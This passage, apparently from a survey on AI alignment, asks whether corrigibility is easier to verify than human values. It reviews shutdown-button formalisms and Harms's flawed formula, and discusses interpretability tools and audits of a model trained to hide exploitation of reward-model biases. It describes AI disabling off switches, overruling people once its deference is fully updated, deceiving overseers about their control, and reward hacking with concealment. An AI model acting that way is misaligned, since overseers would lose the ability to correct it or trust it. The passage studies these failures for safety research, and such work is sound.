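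Adding and subtracting concepts can sometimes express a logical rule. Let f, b and c stand for "featherless", "biped" and "chicken", and let each be 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't. Then f + b − c is 2 for a typical human, 1 for a plucked chicken, 1 for a snake and 0 for an ordinary chicken. A rule that accepts only totals above 1.5 is equivalent to "featherless and biped and not a chicken", and of these four it accepts only the human.

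The rule stops working if the features can have any strength. An object that activates "featherless" at 5 and "biped" at 0 has a total of 5, which is more than the human's. Taking the smaller of f and b would be closer to "and", since it gives 0 for this object and 1 for the human. But adding the two features' directions to a network's activations doesn't make the network take the smaller one. Developers would have to find a place where the model already computes the combination, or build the computation themselves. Yu and colleagues tested only sums, so their results don't show whether a model would treat several features as conditions that must all hold.

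Targets such as corrigibility also depend on relations between concepts. "The developer wants the AI to stop" and "The AI wants the developer to stop" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum of the features for the developer, the AI, wanting and stopping would be the same for both. Language models can distinguish such sentences, so they must somehow represent who wants what. An expression for an alignment target would have to use that representation, and the simple formula of 20 bits per feature and 3 per operator doesn't include the bits needed for it.

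The experiments on moral concepts and preferences each study one kind of representation, and none compares how easily a model's concepts can express human values, user intention, corrigibility and mimicry. Researchers could compare these targets fairly by using one model and one dictionary of features, and looking for the shortest expression of each target that reaches a given accuracy. The test cases would have to include situations in which each target differs from the targets most similar to it.

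Such cases would be easiest to collect for mimicry, because researchers can record what a person does. For user intention, they could ask users what they meant, though users sometimes change their minds or don't know. For corrigibility, they would need examples of an AI helping or hindering its own correction, preferably in ways that are hard to notice. Nobody can yet say what people would endorse after long reflection, so a model might have a short expression for that target that researchers couldn't recognize.

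## Whether simpler targets are easier to verify

The indirect targets are all about equally short to write, but one of them might still be easier to check than the others. Wentworth suggested this in a comment of 2022, after a reader asked what practical difference it would make to aim for corrigibility instead of human values. Spelled out, his argument has three premises:

1. If corrigibility is a coherent concept at all, it is mathematically simple, whereas human values are not.
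2. A simple target has fewer parts that have to match something inside the model.
3. The fewer parts there are, the easier it is to check that developers have found the right concept.

He also mentioned two advantages of corrigibility that don't depend on its simplicity. An AI that is only roughly corrigible may let developers correct its remaining flaws, and they would get to try more than once.

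Herd makes a similar claim about "do what I mean, and check with me". A critic had objected that choosing a goal from a model's concepts would require extremely good interpretability. Herd agreed that certainty would require this, but thought that a simpler target would let the interpretability be less exact. In January 2024 he did not trust language models to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thought they adequately understood the goal of making sure a particular team could shut them down for adjustments.

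The "check with me" part also gives people a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose the AI misreads 5% of instructions but describes its plan before acting, and the person catches 90% of the misreadings. Then only 0.5% of instructions lead to the wrong action. This works only if the AI describes its plans honestly and asks when it should, so developers also have to verify that it has suitable concepts of honesty and doubt.

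### Three senses of "simple"

A concept might be simple because it has a short mathematical definition, because it has a short expression in the model's own concepts, or because people can easily judge individual cases. A concept can be simple in one of these ways but not the others. Whether a computer program will ever stop running can be defined in one line, but no general method can decide it, so nobody can label the hard cases. Sarcasm has no known formula, yet most readers recognize it, and a language model may well have a single feature for it. Most people would recognize their neighbour's dog, but the dog has no short formula, and a model that has never encountered it has no feature for it.

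Wentworth's argument needs a step connecting its first premise, which is about mathematics, to its conclusion, which is about checking. A formula could connect them directly. If researchers had a formula for corrigibility, they could derive how any structure that represents corrigibility must behave, then look for a structure that behaves that way. The conditions for natural latents work like this, since a researcher can test whether a variable meets them without asking anyone what the variable means.

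Without such a formula, developers have to rely on examples that people have labelled, so a short definition helps only if people can apply it to those examples. For instance, people can easily judge whether "those responsible can still correct this AI" is true when someone presses a button and the AI stops, but this is much harder to judge when the AI has written a million lines of code that its developers will depend on next year.

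### How many checks a target needs

Arithmetic supports the second and third premises. Suppose a target has n parts, and developers have a 99% chance of identifying each part correctly, independently of the others. The chance that they identify every part correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five parts and 61% for fifty. To reach 95% with fifty parts, they would need about 99.9% accuracy on each. A target with a tenth as many parts therefore tolerates about ten times the error rate per part, which illustrates Herd's point.

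The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If a tool consistently finds what people believe instead of what is true, it may get every part that involves truth wrong. The number of parts then matters much less than whether the tool has this fault.

Checking by example works differently. Suppose a candidate expression is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. It passes one randomly chosen test with a probability below 1 − ε, and n independent tests with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). If developers choose from 2ᵇ candidates, the chance that any bad one passes every test is at most 2ᵇ × exp(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, they need

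n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The earlier estimates for the featherless biped came from this formula. If the developers fix one candidate before they see the test cases, there is nothing to choose from, so b is zero and the formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/ε. The table gives the number of cases for δ = 0.01 (99% confidence).

| What the developers do | Error rate they can rule out | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
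| Choose among all expressions of 20 bits | Above 1% | 1,850 |
| Choose among all expressions of 2,000 bits | Above 1% | 139,000 |
| Test one expression fixed in advance, of any length | Above 1% | 460 |
| Test 100 expressions fixed in advance | Above 1% | 920 |
| Test one expression fixed in advance, of any length | Above one in a million | 4.6 million |

Simplicity helps while developers are searching, because there are fewer simple candidates and so fewer that fit the examples by chance. Once developers have chosen a candidate, its simplicity doesn't reduce the number of tests it needs. With 460 fresh cases not used in the search, they could test a list of a thousand values as reliably as a single feature, however they found it. If the first candidate failed, they could try another with little extra effort.

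Testing by example has limits. An AI that makes thousands of decisions a day could still make many mistakes at a 1% error rate, and ruling out rarer errors takes far more cases. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of situation that the developers sampled, so the vault's human simulator could go unnoticed.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, finds another advantage in having few objectives. He models people and AIs as ideal reasoners who exchange messages until they probably agree, to within a small margin, on the expected value of each of M objectives. For one person and one AI, the number of messages that he proves sufficient grows roughly as

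MD + M³ / (ε²δ²)

Here D is the number of possible states of the largest task, ε is the margin, and δ is the chance of failing to agree. Going from five objectives to fifty multiplies the first term by ten and the second by a thousand. But even with one objective, D is about a trillion if 40 yes/no facts describe the task's state, so a single simple goal would not by itself make agreement practical.

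### The shutdown problem

The first premise is that corrigibility is mathematically simple if it is coherent. The early attempts to formalize it don't settle whether this is true, but they show how much a short definition can leave out.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that rational agents have reasons by default to resist correction. They studied a small version of the problem, an AI with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements:

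- The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any AI it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Meeting all five is difficult for an AI that maximizes expected utility. If the AI expects 10 units of utility from finishing its task and none from shutting down, it has a reason to disable the button. If developers make shutdown worth 20, the AI has a reason to press the button itself.

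One response is to compensate the AI so that shutdown gives it exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, says the AI should have a reason to keep the shutdown switch working, but no reason to prevent or cause a press. Exact compensation removes the reasons to prevent or cause a press, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to maintain the switch. If the AI expects 10 units of utility whatever happens to the switch, and repairing a broken switch would reduce that to 9, it will leave the switch broken.

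Soares and his co-authors concluded that no proposal had yet met all the requirements. Holtman (2019) went further in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proposing a safety layer for utility maximizers. He proved in a mathematical model of such agents that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes, and found that the agents had an incentive to protect key parts of it. These results concern how to build a corrigible agent, not whether a model that learned from human writing would contain the concept of corrigibility, or in what form.

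### Deference that runs out

A different approach makes the AI uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can either disable its off switch or let a person decide whether to use it. As Nayebi recounts, the robot has a reason to keep the switch if it is unsure how good the outcome would be and treats the person's choice as evidence of this.

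Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an AI's deference to people can fail. The AI defers because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't, but it may do even better by observing them to learn that information. Afterwards, it no longer needs to defer.

Suppose people want either plan A or plan B. The right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, acting alone is worth 0 on average. Deferring to a person who chooses correctly 98% of the time is worth 9.6, so the AI defers. Now suppose it studies people until it is 99% sure that they want A. Acting alone is then worth 9.8. If the person chose B, the AI would still consider A about twice as likely to be right and would overrule them.

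This is harmless if the AI's reasoning is sound and its list of possibilities includes the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example where the list leaves out the truth. An AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. So it has a reason to ask which colour people like, but no reason to listen when they say they don't want the paperclips.

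Some writers accept that an AI should eventually stop deferring to people, arguing that once it has correctly worked out what they want, it will do at least as well without their corrections. But this assumes a learning method that reaches the right answer given enough evidence, and many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could build such a method. If an AI is corrigible only because it is uncertain about human values, developers still have to verify how it learns those values, so the target is no longer simple.

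Wentworth considers fully updated deference the only real barrier that MIRI found in its work on corrigibility, and not a very large one. He suspects the researchers assumed the wrong kind of agent. A corrigible AI might maximize utility over some things without trying to optimize the channel through which people instruct it. Nobody has yet defined such an agent precisely.

### The search for a simple core

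Yudkowsky conjectured that corrigibility has a simple core, which aliens or AIs building an AI might also discover. Starting from this idea, Wentworth reasoned that an AI building a second AI would try to make the two work together as a single optimizer of the first AI's goal. He proposed a similar target for people, in which a person and an AI together optimize the person's values. He thought that whatever rules made this cooperation work should have some of the properties of corrigibility.

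In a later post, Wentworth distinguished three ideas that go by the same name:

- **Christiano's version:** among the strategies that people would rate highly, the ones that do what people want form a separate cluster from the ones that fool them.
- **Yudkowsky's version:** highly intelligent agents have some consistent way of dealing with the agents they build.
- **Wentworth and Lorell's version:** a good solution to one part of a problem leaves the rest of the plan undisturbed, whatever the rest turns out to be, and makes useful information available to it.

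Each version depends on a claim about the world that could be false. If the strategies in Christiano's version differ only by degree, there is no natural boundary to find. Wentworth thinks the pattern in Yudkowsky's version probably appears only in agents well beyond human ability, which makes it dangerous to test. The third version is easier to study because ordinary planning contains many examples. For example, a kitchen assistant asked to chop onions should leave some bowls for the rest of the recipe and mention if there are no onions left. But such examples don't obviously cover shutdown, since an assistant could do both and still refuse to be replaced.

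The three versions could describe one simple concept. Until someone shows this, a developer who finds "corrigibility" in a model has to ask which version it matches, and premise 1 might hold for one version but not another.

### A one-line definition that failed

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only top-level goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI. Harms thinks that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from this one fairly simple idea. A corrigible AI asked for coffee would check that the cup won't burn anyone, then bring it without pursuing any aims of its own. If Harms is right, developers could verify one concept instead of a long list of behaviours.

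He also tried to write the idea as a formula. Let v and v′ be two sets of values, drawn at random from all the values a person might have, and let v(outcome) be how good an outcome is according to v. Let f(actual, revealed) be the outcome the AI brings about, given the person's actual values and the values their actions reveal. In a simplified form, the AI was to maximize the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

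Both terms score the outcome by the values v, although the person's real values are v′. In the first term the person acts as if they had the values v, and in the second they act on v′. The average should be high if people's actions determine what happens, so Harms expected an AI that maximized it to be obedient.

The following year, he reported that the formula rewards an AI for ruining the universe. Suppose, for example, that there are only two sets of values. One gives 1 to a park and 0 to a library, the other does the reverse, and both give −100 to a wasteland. An obedient AI builds whatever the person's actions indicate they want. Half the time, v and v′ are the same, so the two terms cancel. The other half, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so its average reward is 0.5.

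Another AI might obey only when a person's actions don't match their actual values, and create a wasteland when they do. The terms still cancel whenever v and v′ are the same. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −100, so the difference is 101 and the average is 50.5. People normally act on their own values, so this AI would normally create the wasteland.

Harms recommended discarding the formula except as a warning. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the flaw, though he said that few had examined the mathematics. It was not obvious whether the definition was right, but because it was short, the error was easy to prove once someone worked through a small case. Nobody could do that for a thousand-item list of values. Mathematical simplicity has this advantage only if people check the mathematics.

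Harms worried that with the obvious fix, dropping the second term, an AI would maximize only the first and might gather power whenever its instructions were ambiguous, since power is useful for most goals. He still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, because it is simpler and developers may be able to recover if they get it slightly wrong.

However, Harms has become less confident that developers could correct an AI step by step. A mechanic can stop an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault, and normally finds out when the engine is used. Developers who keep removing visible signs of incorrigibility could likewise end up with an AI that looks safe but isn't, and they may not survive finding out. Harms thinks they would need a much better theory of minds to know what else to look for. As of his October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, essentially nobody had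 tested the proposal experimentally.

### Five goals instead of one

Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five shutdown requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the AI earns nothing after it shuts down, it can earn more by tampering with its reward than by any honest action, and some disasters still earn a positive reward. An AI that maximizes only total reward may therefore resist shutdown or tamper with the reward.

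He gives the AI five separate goals instead, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that make other goals much easier or harder to achieve.
5. Do the task.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of its goals, with weights large enough that lower goals can't outweigh higher ones. If the task reward is between −10 and 10, weights of 73 for waiting for approval, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task satisfy this condition for the first goal. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval lowers the sum by 2 × 73 = 146. The other three goals can raise it by at most 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145.

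The parts of this target differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Whether the AI waited is easy to check, but checking truthfulness requires a reliable way to recognize truth, and truth probes often fail outside the setting in which researchers trained them. The five-part calculation, in which 99% accuracy on each part gives 95% overall, can therefore be misleading when one part is as hard to verify as the whole target.

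Nayebi also proves that small errors lead to a small chance of failure in a single round. The abstract describes these as mean-squared errors, but the theorem makes the stronger assumption that the learned version of the AI's overall utility is close to the true one in every possible history, including untested ones. Testing 460 random cases can bound how often errors occur but not how large the worst one is, so the theorem assumes much of what verification is supposed to establish.

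Over several rounds the guarantee is weaker still. Let γ be how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now, and let S be the sum of the first four weights plus the task's weight times its largest possible reward. As the theorem is stated, each safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). The margin for low impact is smaller than α, the weight on low impact, and S is more than 4α because the three weights above it are larger. So the condition requires

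α > 8αγ / (1 − γ)

The theorem gives almost no assurance about an AI that plans ahead. It holds only if γ is below 1/9, which means the AI must care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. Even with γ = 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds is proportional to about 1.1 billion times the error.

Nayebi also proves that no computer program can decide, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an AI that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, which no general method can predict. Nayebi argues that checking becomes practical if developers check only a limited number of the AI's steps. The impossibility result applies to almost any behaviour, so it is not a reason to prefer human values over corrigibility as a target, but it does show that a short definition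 of a target doesn't guarantee a general way to check it.

Even a correct check for corrigibility wouldn't establish that an AI is beneficial. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. His design gives people a net benefit only if, among other things, they switch the AI off whenever their information suggests that its action would make things worse. Corrigibility makes the AI's goal simpler partly by leaving more of the work to the people in charge.

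### Whether human values come back in

One commenter on Wentworth's 2022 update did not see why corrigibility should be an easier target than human values. The commenter argued that to follow an order as the person meant it, an AI has to understand much that the order leaves out, such as that it should not be pursued to extremes. The commenter asked why developers who can make an AI understand and care about all this would not just tell it to build a utopia.

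Low impact raises the same difficulty. Every action has countless side effects, which can range from moving air molecules to breaking a vase, and people care about only some of them. Nayebi measures impact by how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. His proofs hold for any set of goals, but whether the AI protects the vase depends on which goals are chosen.

An AI needs to know much less about human values to follow most instructions than to decide the future of humanity. To fetch coffee, it needs to know that people dislike burns and spills, but not how they would weigh freedom against happiness in circumstances no one has experienced. If it is unsure, it can ask. This makes instruction-following easier to verify for everyday tasks, where people can recognize a mistake. The advantage shrinks as tasks become more ambitious, and an instruction to "build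 a utopia" would require the AI to know nearly all of human values.

As Yudkowsky argued to Wentworth, human values also include corrigibility. The two targets therefore overlap, and corrigibility is easier to verify only insofar as it leaves out the hardest parts of human values.

Another commenter objected that the argument for a simple core is circular because it assumes that AIs in general would use corrigibility when they build other AIs. If corrigibility isn't a natural concept, AIs would use some other method, such as copying their goals directly, and there would be no examples to learn the concept from. A different commenter replied that "whatever I would do to build the best possible second AI" may be a natural concept whether or not the answer is corrigibility. In that case, the concept would be natural, but developers could no longer be sure that it means what they want.

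A better reply starts from the conjecture itself, which concerns an AI that knows it might make mistakes. Such an AI has a reason to keep the ability to correct what it builds, because it might copy its own goal wrongly. The argument is then no longer circular, but it depends on how often capable AIs would find correction more useful than copying their goals more accurately. Even if they often would, Yudkowsky's separate objection that corrigibility is a reflective concept would remain.

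### Bounded tasks

A bounded task such as proving a given theorem can be simple in all three senses. A valid proof has a precise definition, a model that does mathematics probably has a concept of one, and a computer can check each step. Developers don't need to find that concept, because they can check the proof the model produces.

An AI might find a correct proof by taking over other people's computers, so the target has to limit the means as well as specify the result. "Use only this computer, for at most an hour" is easier to check than "don't do anything people would object to", though an AI might still follow the limit literally while defeating its purpose. Physical tasks are harder to limit. MIRI researchers discuss duplicating a strawberry, where it is fairly easy to recognize success but harder to confirm that there were no harmful side effects.

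A reader of Harms's work pointed to an approach by the technologist Eric Drexler, in which AIs have very bounded goals and corrigibility follows as a side effect. The reader saw signs of this in teams of AI models that write software together, each doing a fairly simple job. But the reader also expected developers to be tempted by less bounded goals, which limits what the approach can achieve even if each small task is easy to verify.

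### Simple concepts that are nearly right

Harms imagines an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off. He thinks it might do so without much effect on the world, however intelligent it was. But if developers chose "stay switched off" by mistake, the AI might try to remove everyone who could switch it on again. The two goals are about equally short, and an AI that had only one chance to switch itself off would behave the same under either.

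A reader of Wentworth's plan accidentally provided a mathematical example by suggesting that an AI should maximize the information its actions carry about the user's commands, plus the information that changes in the world carry about its actions. Wentworth imagined someone typing 1 to turn on a light and 0 to turn it off. If the AI instead places a coin heads up for 1 and tails up for 0, its action carries one bit of information about the command, and the coin carries one bit about the action. The AI scores two bits, the same as it would for operating the light. The reader later passed on a reply explaining that the original method had another term, for information flowing from the world to the user, and agreeing that the formula without it would have this problem.

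Random testing is a poor way to find such mistakes. If a rival concept differs from the intended one in only one case in a thousand, 460 random cases have just a 37% chance of including one where the two differ. Developers do better to list the likely rivals and design a test for each, which is clearly easier for a simple target. If a target has three features and each has ten plausible substitutes, 30 rivals differ in exactly one feature and 1,330 differ in at least one. A list of a thousand values, with ten substitutes for each, has 10,000 rivals that differ in exactly one value, and far too many combinations to test.

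Whether a near miss is more dangerous for a simple target depends on what goes wrong. One of Harms's examples is an AI that accepts correction from wise adults but not from less competent people. Its developers could probably still correct it. They might be unable to correct an AI whose goal was for the people responsible for it to *believe* they can correct it. That goal is as simple as the intended one and matches it whenever those people are right about their control, but the AI could achieve it by deceiving them. To tell the two goals apart, developers could secretly disconnect an off switch that its operators still trusted, then check whether the model's representation tracked the switch's actual state or the operators' belief about it.

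## What interpretability tools can confirm about a concept

The test with the disconnected off switch works only if developers know which structure in the model to watch. To know that, they first have to decide what counts as a structure. Wentworth's objection to techniques such as ROME was that researchers choose whatever is easiest to measure. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he imagines someone trying to represent a neural network as a decision tree, a chart of yes/no questions. Reproducing the network's behavior takes an enormous tree, so they conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. Wentworth would say that they chose the wrong units. Good units depend on the network and the world it learned from, so researchers have to discover them.

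Wentworth wants a robust definition of a network's units, and he thinks one is possible because people have found robust definitions before. For example, engineers who don't want a device to leak secrets by radio might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside the device. An attacker could still recover the secrets from more complicated statistical patterns. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, no analysis of the radio signal will help the attacker, because mutual information measures every kind of dependence.

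Without such a definition, researchers can at least check whether a method gives consistent results. If a network has one correct set of units and a method finds it, running the method twice should give the same set.

### Dictionaries that disagree

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations x from a few features in its dictionary. If f lists the strengths of the features and x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimizes

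‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training starts from random numbers determined by an arbitrary value called the seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity within pairs, once using the directions that detect each feature and once using the directions that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama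 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to something unrelated. Developers who find no feature for "what this user intends" can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because a dictionary trained with another seed might include such a feature.

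The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, though they used smaller dictionaries. But a method can also be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes, mainly for GPT-2 Small. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, which fell when a feature added information the smaller dictionary had been missing and rose when it duplicated information already there. A dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase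 "make sure".

Larger dictionaries also merge concepts that smaller ones keep apart. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Training may therefore produce a "blue square" feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

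Leask and colleagues tested whether real features were combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from one dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four components, out of a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

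This makes description length harder to interpret. Picking one feature from the larger dictionary takes about 16 bits, while picking its four components from the shorter list takes about 45 bits. Both describe roughly the same direction in the same model. A target might have a short description only because the sparsity penalty led the autoencoder to merge the target's parts into one feature.

### Many explanations of one network

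Developers also need to know how a model computes with its concepts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether standard methods lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The researchers listed every circuit in the network, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

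They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. They checked each candidate with interchange tests. In each test, they ran the network on one input, replaced the activations that supposedly represented a variable with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed every test, in a total of 159 different placements.

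As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Large models perform many tasks, so their behaviour may constrain the explanations more. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had multiple explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might not have multiple explanations, but say that someone would have to show why.

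They point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network does and lets people control it. That is less reassuring for retargeting. The explanations of the XOR network agree on its four possible inputs but attribute the computation to different neurons, so they may predict different results from an edit. A developer who rewires a model based on one explanation is relying on it where the others may disagree.

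Interchange tests also depend on how researchers translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this translation can take any form, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted translation can map each intervention to whichever activations make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The test can then succeed because of the translation, even if the network does not compute the algorithm's variables itself.

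Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear translations, in which a variable corresponds to directions in the activations. A successful test is then informative, but researchers may miss concepts that the model encodes in some other way. A more flexible translation might find those concepts, or might seem to find concepts that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. Causal tests therefore don't answer Wentworth's objection, because researchers have to assume something about the units before they can run a test.

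### Reading activations as text

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences, so researchers don't have to choose a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic. The method uses two further copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it.
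2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close, and trains the reconstructor to come closer.

The finished versions explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0%.

This training doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for writing anything true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries imagining what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage, and trained both copies on these summaries first. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the two copies were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering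 their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

Researchers checked whether the descriptions were right in several ways. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. This suggests the description captured only part of what the model was using to plan the rhyme.

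Stronger evidence came from an early version of the same model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers guessed that the training data paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. The guess could have been wrong, so finding the data supports the descriptions.

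The researchers could not directly check claims about the model's beliefs. To study whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they varied how much its situation resembled a test and looked for matching changes in the descriptions. The descriptions mentioned a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of real tests, they mentioned one more than 5% of the time, and in seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results support using the descriptions to compare situations, but not to measure how strongly the model believes something. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the descriptions showed its suspicion less often than its own written answers did.

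The descriptions also contain many false statements about what the model has just read, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check this against the text, but they have no comparable record of what a model wants or believes, so nobody knows whether the same rules of thumb apply there. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could add a plausible inference that the activations don't contain.

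### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method that calculates a list of words directly from the model's weights and activations. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a small change in the activations would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. Let h be the activations at some layer and h_final those at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The method calculates

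J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions in a thousand texts. The derivative measures how much the last layer changes when the earlier one does. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own output step gives a score for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

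For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the readings included the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the representations the lens finds. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens readings in those situations came to include "ethical" and "honest". Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour depended on them, but it doesn't show that they match what people mean by "honest" in unfamiliar cases.

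The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the paper discusses extending it to phrases. It doesn't detect most of the model's features, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise. It also produces only a list of words, which doesn't show who wants what, and a target such as user intention depends on that. Natural language autoencoders can describe such relations, but their descriptions may be wrong.

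### Audits for a planted goal

Researchers can test reading tools more directly by giving a model a hidden goal and asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues built the best-known example, which later teams have reused. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

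The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, or search the training data. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models; finding the chocolate alone wasn't enough.

Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed if its training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text only. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the hidden goal without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.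 The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

Agents did well when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, because they quickly found the invented documents. The natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit in that condition. They did worse when they could also search the data from later stages, because they expected the problem to be there and spent most of their time on it.

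Gurnee and colleagues report similar findings for two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited reward models' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one prone to writing malicious code.

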